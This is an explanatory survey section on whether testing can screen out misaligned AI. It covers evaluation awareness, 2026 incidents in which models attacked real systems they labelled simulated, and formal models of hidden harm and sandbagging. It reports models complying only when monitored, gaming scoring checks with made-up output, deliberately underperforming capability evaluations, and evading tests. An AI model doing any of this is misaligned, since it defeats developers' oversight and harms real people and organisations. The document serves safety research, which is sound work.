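The results above depend on the AI's payoffs, which a developer does not know. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* derives a bound that does not depend on them. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much the things an AI observes reduce the uncertainty about whether it is in a test or in deployment. If I is the mutual information, measured in natural units, and B is the greatest harm that a single run can do, then

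gap between average harm in tests and in deployment ≤ B × √(2I).

The bound holds when tests and deployment have equal weight in the calculation and the same action counts as equally harmful in both. The proof uses the fact that the AI's action cannot contain more information about its situation than its observations do.

If a single clue is right 60% of the time, I is 0.02, and the AI's defection rates in tests and deployment can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the clue is right 90% of the time, I is 0.37 and the bound is 86 points. In the earlier example, the AI with R = 1 faced 100 tests with clues that were right 90% of the time, and its gap was 52 points. The gap could have been larger, but the AI sometimes complied when the clue pointed to deployment, to protect its record.

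Unlike the pass rates above, this bound does not improve with the number of tests. More tests give a better estimate of how often the AI defects in tests, but the rate in deployment can still differ. The bound is also hard to use, because the mutual information in a long interaction is usually impossible to calculate. A long task may reveal far more than any one part of it, because weak clues can add up. About 40 independent clues that are each right 60% of the time are together right about 90% of the time.

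The same paper tries to reduce the information an AI can use by training the AI rather than changing the tests. It trains a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which of two contexts the model is in, and trains the model to make the classifier fail. In experiments on two small open-weight models, from the Qwen and Llama families, this could remove harmful behaviour that the experimenters had tied to a particular context, such as writing insecure code only when the prompt gave a certain year. But in the insecure-code experiments, the behaviour stopped while the classifier could still identify the context, so the training had not removed the information. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared and then came back as the training pressure increased. In the game-theoretic models above, such training might lower τ and δ, but a developer could not assume that it had lowered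 them to 50%.

### The cost of realistic tests

A developer that wants better screening can run more tests or make each one harder to recognise as a test. In the table of pass rates, 100 tests with 90% accurate clues expose slightly more misaligned AIs than 1,000 tests with 99% accurate clues. Making the tests realistic enough to cut the clues' accuracy from 99% to 90% is therefore worth the money if it makes each test less than ten times as expensive. If proof of deployment is common enough to put q above the threshold, the developer can improve screening only by making the tests more realistic.

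*Entanglement between an AI and its environment* sets out an unproved conjecture that convincing tests take too many resources to build for complex, high-stakes work, where realism matters most. *Open Problems* reports that its authors have not yet found a satisfactory formal definition of the kind of complexity involved. They would also count a counterexample as a major advance, meaning a broad class of complex tasks for which developers can use few resources to build tests that an AI cannot tell from real deployment.

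Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that the most economically valuable tasks may also be the hardest to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues leave the question open, because more capable AI will both help developers build realistic tests and be better at recognising them. Whether a developer's τ and q rise or fall over time will depend on whether test realism or AI systems' ability to recognise tests improves faster.

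## Evidence on whether current AI systems recognise tests

The results for an AI with imperfect recall depend on tests looking like the real task. Current AI systems can often tell the two apart when asked, and some appear to behave better when they suspect a test. But in several incidents in 2026, AI systems mistook real companies and people for part of a simulation.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways. They ask a model to classify a transcript as a test or a real interaction, count how often it mentions a test unprompted, or check whether it behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. A model that can easily distinguish tests from real use may still rarely mention being tested.

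### Telling tests from real use

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell benchmarks from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

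If the AI's ratings of tests and of real interactions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.83 means it can tell the two apart correctly about 75% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' model, independent clues of that accuracy would roughly triple the number of tests needed for screening. But 0.83 is an average over very different material. A school maths problem is easy to recognise as a test, while a coding task copied from a real user's work may not be. A developer needs to know the accuracy on its own tests, which could be much higher or lower.

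A model may also distinguish tests from real use without being asked to. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of six open-weight models from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing the user as a real person and the other as an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity between the paired prompts as a scale to score ordinary conversations and questions from an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the scale separated the conversations from the benchmark questions with an AUC above 0.7, but at some other layers it did worse than chance.

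Heidari and colleagues compared versions of the two Olmo models saved at successive stages of training. The distinction was already there before fine-tuning, when the models had only learned to predict text. It became clearer after the first round of fine-tuning and then stayed about the same.

An agent that can explore its surroundings may find much stronger clues than a prompt contains. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on an agent it had placed in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

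### Why spoken awareness is only a lower bound

Kovařík and colleagues give an early example of a model mentioning a test unprompted. Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and it planned to get some answers wrong. It then wrote that this seemed like a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers.

A model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning, so the share of runs that mention a test is a lower bound on the share in which the model suspects one. To see how often models mention tests, Heidari and colleagues gave their six models 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark, three times each, and had another model look for signs in the answers that the model knew it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained none. The internal scale hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with a correlation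 below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

The scale may be too crude to show what a model detects about a single question. Even so, these models' internal activity differs between benchmark questions and ordinary conversations, while a developer who only counted how often they mention being tested would conclude that they almost never notice tests.

A model's answers can also depend on who it expects to read them. In an experiment reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic researchers interrupted Claude Mythos 5 during a replayed cyberattack and asked whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged that they might in 13% of ordinary replies, and in 27% of replies when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. A misaligned AI that wanted to be deployed would have a further reason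 not to mention that it recognised a test, because the developer might respond by making the tests more realistic.

The lower bound applies only to how often a model suspects a test, not to how often it is right. A model that suspected a test in every run, including real ones, would have no useful information about which runs were tests. To estimate the accuracy of clues, a developer must also know how often the model mentions tests during real use. Some deployed models do claim to be in a simulation.

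Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and keep the test the same. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes researchers trying this by identifying patterns of internal activity linked to recognising a test and suppressing them while the model worked through test scenarios. The model then took misaligned actions more often in some scenarios. Some of the unmodified model's good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the tests, though suppressing internal activity can have side effects that also change behaviour.

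Models that mention tests less often do not necessarily recognise them less often. In simulations of work at an AI company, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, but both models could distinguish tests from deployment.

More recent models have made it harder to avoid tests being recognised. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed a cyberattack with several models in a simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, unlike earlier Claude models. The researchers think this may be partly because it wrote more often than they did that someone might be evaluating its alignment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was left out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation so often that the researchers could not trust the results.

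### Mistaking the real world for a test

The cyberattack in those replays really happened during a test. In 2026, tests of Claude models by Anthropic and AISI affected the world, which the game-theoretic models assume tests don't do.

Anthropic describes four incidents involving seven test runs and four versions of Claude. In each test, the AI had to break into a fictional target's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model then entered a real company's database.

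AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge for which testers had deliberately turned on internet access. In ten of them, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

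In both cases, Mythos 5 often described real systems or people as simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the first case separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

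Stronger evidence often changed what the model wrote without changing what it did. Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the software and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took action outside the test environment in about 45% of them. One line stating explicitly that the system was live on the public internet stopped the planned upload, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the software instead.

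Järviniemi and colleagues found an even larger gap between what models say and what they do. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But stating that the target was real did not lower the attack rate, and the model attacked in every replay even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

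The position of the information may explain why Anthropic's single line worked better than AISI's 16 edits, which were in a summary of past work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of which systems were off limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

The replays were simulations, so a model that treated the people in them as fake was correct. This makes it hard to know how the models would have acted if they had been fully convinced the people were real. However, it does not explain why the same models said that real people would be harmed and then attacked them anyway.

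In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a company that it recognised as real, because it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model acted against it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate from 69% of replays to 23%.

### Why the mistake matters for the models

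If a misaligned AI in Chen and colleagues' game mistakes deployment for a test, it complies by accident, which benefits the developer. In the 2026 incidents, models made the same mistake while doing harm. Anthropic ran newer models through simulated versions of its incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that its surroundings, or the people in them, were fake.

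The difference may come from what kind of test the AI thinks it is in. An AI that suspects its alignment is being assessed has a reason to behave well, as Opus 5.5 may have done, but one that thinks it is attacking dummy computers in an exercise may see no reason to hold back. A single number for how well an AI recognises tests does not distinguish between these beliefs.

Real effects also make testing less valuable. To extend Chen and colleagues' model, suppose that a defection in a test has probability h of doing as much damage as one in deployment. In the earlier example with G = 0.1, R = 3 and ten tests, a misaligned AI complies 68% of the time, so the developer loses 0.25 on average by deploying it. Exposing the AI in a test avoids this loss but causes an expected loss of h. If the AI's behaviour stays the same, the test is worth running only if h is below 0.25.

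The value of h is probably tiny for most tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as the four it describes. But AISI's challenge provided internet access by default, so nothing in the set-up prevented a harmful action from reaching outside systems. AISI has since stopped providing that access by default.

### Which assumptions the data can check

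Kovařík and colleagues distinguish two parts of an AI's situational awareness: how well it understands the way its developer trains, tests and deploys it, and how well it can tell which of these is happening in a particular run. In the main model of a forgetful AI, the AI fully knows the testing scheme but cannot identify the current run. Most of the experiments above measure only the second part.

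| Assumption in the models | What the data show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tests look like deployment (τ and δ are 50%) | Models tell them apart better than chance | Their accuracy on a given developer's tests |
| The AI never finds proof of deployment (q = 0) | Mythos 5 dismissed strong evidence that its surroundings were real | How often a misaligned AI would find such proof and act on it |
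| Tests have no effect on the world | False in the 2026 incidents | How often other developers' tests affect outside systems |
| The AI cares only about deployment | Models often misbehave openly in tests | R and L for any real system |
| The AI plans across tests and deployment | Researchers have built a model that reasons in a similar way | Whether ordinary training produces such planning |

Newer models may be getting better at noticing when they are dealing with real systems. Anthropic took two of its incident transcripts, stopped each just before a harmful step, and asked several models whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65% of replies for one transcript and 79% for the other, while Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at most 22%. This improvement would have been useful in the 2026 incidents, but if a model were misaligned in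 the way Chen and colleagues assume, recognising real systems more often would raise q and could make further tests useless.

No experiment here measures R or L, and current models do not always act as if deployment were all that mattered to them. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models tasks in which they could score well by doing something nobody intended. Every frontier model they tested did so at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. In one case, a model found that an article it had to summarise was missing, saw that the scoring program checked only the format, and made up a summary. A strategic AI protecting its chance of deployment would have a reason to avoid such visible misbehaviour, which is easier to explain as an attempt to score well on the task.

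These data also cannot reveal the prior, π. The games define misalignment by what the AI wants in deployment, and a system may misbehave in a test because it is careless or misunderstands its instructions. A high rate of bad behaviour in tests would still be a reason to worry about a system.

Behaviour in tests also does not show that a system plans across tests and deployment. A model that behaves better when it notices a test may have learned a habit in training, without considering later deployment. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case that involved no planning. Researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else.

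The closest evidence of planning comes from a model that researchers deliberately made more likely to plan. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to want to help as many users as possible over time, to treat rules as a means to an end, and to understand how monitoring works. They gave it jobs with company rules that conflicted with helping the user, such as a rule to always recommend the more expensive of two plans. They rewarded it for following the rules, but only in sessions where a file showed that somebody was monitoring it, so it earned the same reward whether it always complied or complied only when monitored.

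Before this last round of training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the job. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. In one session, the model reasoned that breaking the rule might get it taken out of service, and future users would lose its help. This resembles a misaligned AI that passes tests for the chance to act on its own aims later, but the model did not have to guess whether it was monitored, because the file stated this.

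The same reward training alone did not produce this gap. A comparison model without the added aims showed no such pattern in two of the three jobs. In the third, the effect was smaller and came from following policy rather than from reasoning about oversight. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues also cite work that found that scheming was rare in unmodified frontier agents unless the prompts encouraged it. That evidence also comes from tests, and an AI that recognised the tests and wanted to hide its aims would have passed them.

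## Harm that tests do not register

In the models above, the developer recognises every defection in a test, and only misaligned AIs defect. In practice, a reviewer may overlook a subtle flaw in code, or mistake an aligned AI's accidental flaw for a defection. Either error can stop tests from separating aligned AIs from misaligned ones, even when the AI cannot tell a test from deployment.

### Harm that looks like compliance

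Kovařík and colleagues give the misaligned coding assistant a third action, which they call pretending. The assistant pretends by doing whatever best serves its aims without any risk of detection, such as adding a weakness so slight that reviewers always judge the code secure. Pretending is worth more to the assistant than complying and less than defecting openly. Because the company cannot distinguish pretending from complying, a misaligned assistant never complies.

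They do not calculate how often it would defect openly, but the compliance formula gives the answer. Let an open defection in deployment be worth 1 to the AI, and let pretending be worth u. A run that looks clean now brings the AI u instead of L, so the best probability of keeping a run clean is

γ = N/(N + 1) × 1/(1 − u),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. It reaches 1 when u = 1/(N + 1), and from that point on the AI never defects openly. With 1,000 tests the threshold is 1/1,001, so hidden harm worth 0.1% of an open defection is enough.

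| Value of hidden harm to the AI, u | Misaligned AIs that pass 1,000 tests | Open defections in 10,000 uses, if deployed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.002% | 109 |
| 0 | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | 100% | 0 |

A failed test would now deprive the AI of the value of its hidden harm, so the last row holds for the same reason that enough tests make an AI with a positive L always comply.

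How bad this is for the company depends on whether the harm is proportional to the AI's payoff. If it is, 10,000 hidden harms at u = 0.001 do as much damage as ten open defections, whereas an AI that expected no tests would defect openly 10,000 times. The tests are then still very useful, but running more of them no longer helps, because the AI would still do hidden harm in every use. If the harm is not proportional, something the AI values very little could do the company great harm without warning, because both types have perfect records.

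Harm that reviewers sometimes catch is less of a problem than harm they never notice, because a developer can make up for missed detections by running more tests, while no number of tests reveals harm that reviewers never notice. The following extension is not in the papers. Suppose reviewers notice each open defection with probability r, and that the AI has no hidden harm available and loses nothing by complying. The AI then does best by defecting at a rate of 1/(r(N + 1)), where N is the number of tests, and it still passes about 37% of the time. If reviewers catch one defection in ten, 1,000 tests hold the AI to a defection rate of about 1%, roughly what 100 tests would achieve with perfect reviewers.

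### Accidents by aligned AIs

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none, so a harmful outcome does not by itself show misalignment. In Chen and colleagues' model, a harmful outcome does show misalignment, because aligned AIs never fail a test. The extension below, another that is not in the papers, drops that assumption.

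Suppose an aligned coding assistant writes vulnerable code by accident in 0.1% of runs. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37%. A company that allows no failures therefore rejects 63% of such assistants.

Suppose also that a misaligned assistant loses nothing by complying, is just as prone to accidents, and values an accidental vulnerability as much as a deliberate one. If it could choose any failure rate, it would choose 1 in 1,001, slightly below 0.1%. Accidents alone make it fail more often than that, so it tries to comply in every run. The two types then behave identically, and a clean record does not change the odds of misalignment. The tests make the misaligned assistant as safe as an aligned one, but the company has to discard 63% of the assistants of each type to keep it that safe.

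The obvious remedy is to allow a few failures. The table shows the outcome of each rule when the company initially believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and a misaligned assistant plays its best reply to that rule.

| Failures allowed in 1,000 tests | Aligned AIs that pass | Misaligned AIs that pass | Misaligned AI's failures in 10,000 uses | Chance that an AI that passes is misaligned |
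|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 52% | 16 | 41% |
| 2 | 92% | 60% | 23 | 40% |
| 3 | 98% | 66% | 29 | 40% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 73% | 43 | 42% |

Allowing two failures lets most of the aligned assistants pass, but it also lets a misaligned one defect deliberately, which more than doubles its failure rate. Running fewer tests has a similar drawback. If the company ran only 100 tests and allowed no failures, 90% of aligned assistants would pass, and the chance that an assistant that passed was misaligned would fall to 29%. But a misaligned assistant would then fail about 100 times in 10,000 uses.

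Accidents do less damage to screening if the misaligned AI dislikes complying, as in the main model. Such an AI never accepts a failure rate below 1/(R + 1). With R = 99, that is 1%, ten times the aligned AI's accident rate, so the developer can set a limit between the two. If it allows five failures in 1,000 tests, 99.9% of aligned AIs pass and only about 2.5% of misaligned ones do. More tests with the same 0.5% limit separate the two types almost perfectly. But if R is above 999, the misaligned AI is willing to fail as rarely as an aligned one, and no limit separates them.

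Two AIs with the same failure rate can cause different amounts of harm, because an AI that fails on purpose can choose when to fail. A developer might therefore examine each failure and forgive only the accidents. However, Kovařík and colleagues warn that a deceptive AI may prefer misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake, and forgiving such mistakes gives it a further reason to misbehave in this way.

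Großmann advises fixing the standard in advance, as negligence law does when it judges an act by what people could have known at the time. Otherwise, almost any harm can later count as "unintended" and so as evidence of misalignment. A developer following this advice would decide before testing what counts as a failure and how many failures to allow.

### Whether a finite set of tests can identify an aligned AI

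Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a more general argument about records that fit both types. The argument concerns an AI that can detect signs of being tested, and it relies on three assumptions.

1. The tester observes the AI's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The AI can act on a signal that is correlated with being tested.
3. There are two possible AIs that behave identically in every tested situation and differently in some others.

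No analysis of the test results can then tell those two AIs apart, because they behave identically in every tested situation and so are equally likely to produce any given set of results.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The theorem shows that a misaligned AI can have a perfect record, but not how likely an AI with such a record is to be misaligned. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that tests are useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

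In a small simulation, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. A bridge on the grid has guardrails in every test layout but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first fails 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first fails 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. The missing guardrails are evidence that appears only in deployment. A tester who removed the guardrails from a few test layouts would have caught the second agent quickly.

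Santos-Grueiro also built a language model with such a switch by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. With the wording used in training, it was right every time on new prompts. When he reworded those statements, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and produced the deployment label just once. The experiment shows that a model can easily learn such a switch if trained to, though this one depended on the exact wording. It is weak evidence about what ordinary training produces.

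The theorem is compatible with Chen and colleagues' screening result because the two make different assumptions.

| | Screening result | Non-identifiability theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can tell | Nothing that makes it nearly certain of deployment | Something correlated with being tested |
| Which misaligned AIs it covers | Those that play a best reply and would rather not be deployed than comply | Any that behave well in every test |
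| Tests | As many as the developer needs | A fixed, finite set |
| Conclusion | The share of misaligned AIs that pass approaches zero | Some misaligned AI is indistinguishable from an aligned one |

In Chen and colleagues' model, a misaligned AI could also comply in every test, but it would rather be rejected than comply in deployment. The screening result therefore depends as much on the AI's preferences as on the realism of the tests. Santos-Grueiro also derives a version of the earlier information bound, under which an AI with no clues about whether it is being tested must behave the same way in tests and in deployment. This bound does not protect against hidden harm, because an AI that pretends in every run behaves the same way in both, and its record still matches an aligned AI's.

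Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows more precisely when adding tests helps. Imagine a self-driving car that is unsafe only in snow. Snow appears in a share ε of the tests and in a larger share δ of one customer's journeys, and makes each journey more harmful by an amount H. A tester who runs N random tests has to estimate the average harm per journey without knowing whether the car is safe or unsafe in snow. Whatever method the tester uses, in at least one of the two cases the average error is no smaller than

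(δH/4) × (1 − ε)^N.

This minimum error shrinks towards zero as tests are added if ε is positive, but stays the same if it never snows in the tests (ε = 0). With ε = 0.001, it takes 2,996 tests to have a 95% chance of at least one in snow, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Under Chen and colleagues' condition on clues, testing a strategic AI with R = 1 took about 9,200 tests, twice the 99% figure, because the AI might defect only half the time when it saw the rare clue.

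Srivastava also describes a trigger that depends on a secret key. Under common cryptographic assumptions, whoever holds the key can set off the harmful behaviour in every real use, while a tester without the key has almost no chance of finding a triggering input. Such a trigger is more relevant to sabotage by a person than to an AI that has developed its own aims.

### Limiting the AI's information

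A developer that cannot learn an AI's type can still limit the harm it could do if misaligned. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study this in *Friend or Foe* for an AI that advises on medical treatment. Suppose a hospital gains 1 by treating a patient who needs treatment and loses 1 by treating one who does not. It knows that 30% of patients need treatment, but not which ones.

The hospital chooses one further attribute of its patients to reveal to the AI, such as a pattern in their heartbeats. The AI reports what share of the patients with and without that attribute need treatment, and the hospital treats a group if its reported share is at least half. An aligned AI reports the true shares, while a misaligned AI lies to do as much harm as it can, though its figures must agree with the known overall share of 30%.

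If the hospital is willing to mistreat at most 10% of patients, it should choose an attribute that only 10% of them have. A misaligned AI can claim that everyone with the attribute needs treatment when none of them do. It cannot get the other 90% treated, because only a third of them would need treatment even if everyone who needs it were in that group. The hospital's payoff per patient is therefore between −0.1 and 0.1. An attribute that 30% of patients have would widen the range to between −0.3 and 0.3.

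A hospital that cared only about its average payoff would have no reason to prefer the 10% attribute. If π is the chance that the AI is misaligned, and the hospital gives the worst case weight π and the best case weight 1 − π, then telling the AI an attribute that picks out a share q of patients is worth q(1 − 2π). The hospital should therefore tell the AI the 30% attribute if π is below 1/2 and nothing if π is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, it is indifferent between all the options. A hospital that also wants to limit its losses may have reason to choose the 10% attribute.

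The AI can lie more easily when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose 40% need it, and the hospital reveals an attribute that 40% have. The AI can claim that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do, which agrees with the total. In the worst case, everyone with the attribute needs treatment and nobody else does, so the hospital treats the 60% who don't need it. The hospital can prevent this by choosing an attribute that slightly fewer than 20% of patients have, because the AI can then no longer justify treating the rest.

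| Share of patients with the attribute | Worst case | Best case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| No attribute revealed | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The AI is worth using at a higher risk of misalignment if the hospital knows more about the attribute. In the earlier case, where 30% of patients need treatment and the chance of misalignment is 50%, the hospital gains nothing on average by using the AI. If the hospital can find an attribute for which it is sure that at least 16% of the patients in each group need treatment, the AI can no longer direct it to a group in which nobody does, and its average payoff rises to about 0.027. By adjusting this minimum share to the risk, the hospital can gain from using the AI until the chance of misalignment reaches 71%.

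The hospital needs to know how many patients need treatment, how common each attribute is, and what treatment is worth. It doesn't need to know R, L or whether the AI can recognise a test, and it needs π only to decide how much risk to take. The limit on harm holds even if nobody ever discovers which treatments were unnecessary. No testing rule has this property. But the limit covers only harm caused through the hospital's treatment decisions. Fudenberg and Liang describe their approach as complementary to testing, and leave repeated use and partly aligned AIs to future work.

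### Limiting what the AI may do

When an AI acts for itself, the developer has to limit actions instead of information. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives an example in which the developer knows neither how capable an AI is nor how biased. The AI might, for instance, spend money for its developer. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the AI learns this amount but would like to spend b more. It can spend at most c, which measures its capability, and the developer can cap its spending at a lower amount.

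If the developer knew the AI's bias, the best limit would be 1 − b, which is tighter for a more biased AI, or c if c is lower. A limit of 1 − b restrains the AI only when the right amount is between 1 − 2b and 1. The average of those amounts is 1 − b, so in those cases the AI is as likely to spend too little as too much.

The developer first evaluates the AI's capability and commits to a limit for each score. The AI can deliberately score below its true capability but cannot score above it. Whether the evaluation is useful depends on how bias varies with capability.

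- If more capable AIs are less biased, the ideal limit rises with the score. With b = 0.5 − 0.4c, it is 0.8 for an AI with a capability of 0.8 and 0.9 for one with a capability of 1. Underperforming would only bring a tighter limit, so the AI shows its true capability, and the developer does as well as if it had known the AI's type.
- If more capable AIs are more biased, the ideal limit can fall as the score rises. With b = 0.4c − 0.1, it is 0.78 at a capability of 0.8 and 0.7 at a capability of 1. The more capable AI would deliberately score 0.8 to get the looser limit. The developer can do no better than set the same limit for every AI, about 0.75 if capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the evaluation adds nothing.

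Bergemann and colleagues assume that the developer knows exactly how bias depends on capability and how common each capability level is. The hospital in Fudenberg and Liang's model needs no such knowledge of the AI. A developer that does not know whether more capable AIs are more or less biased can still set one limit for all of them, but cannot tell whether a high score is a reason to loosen that limit.
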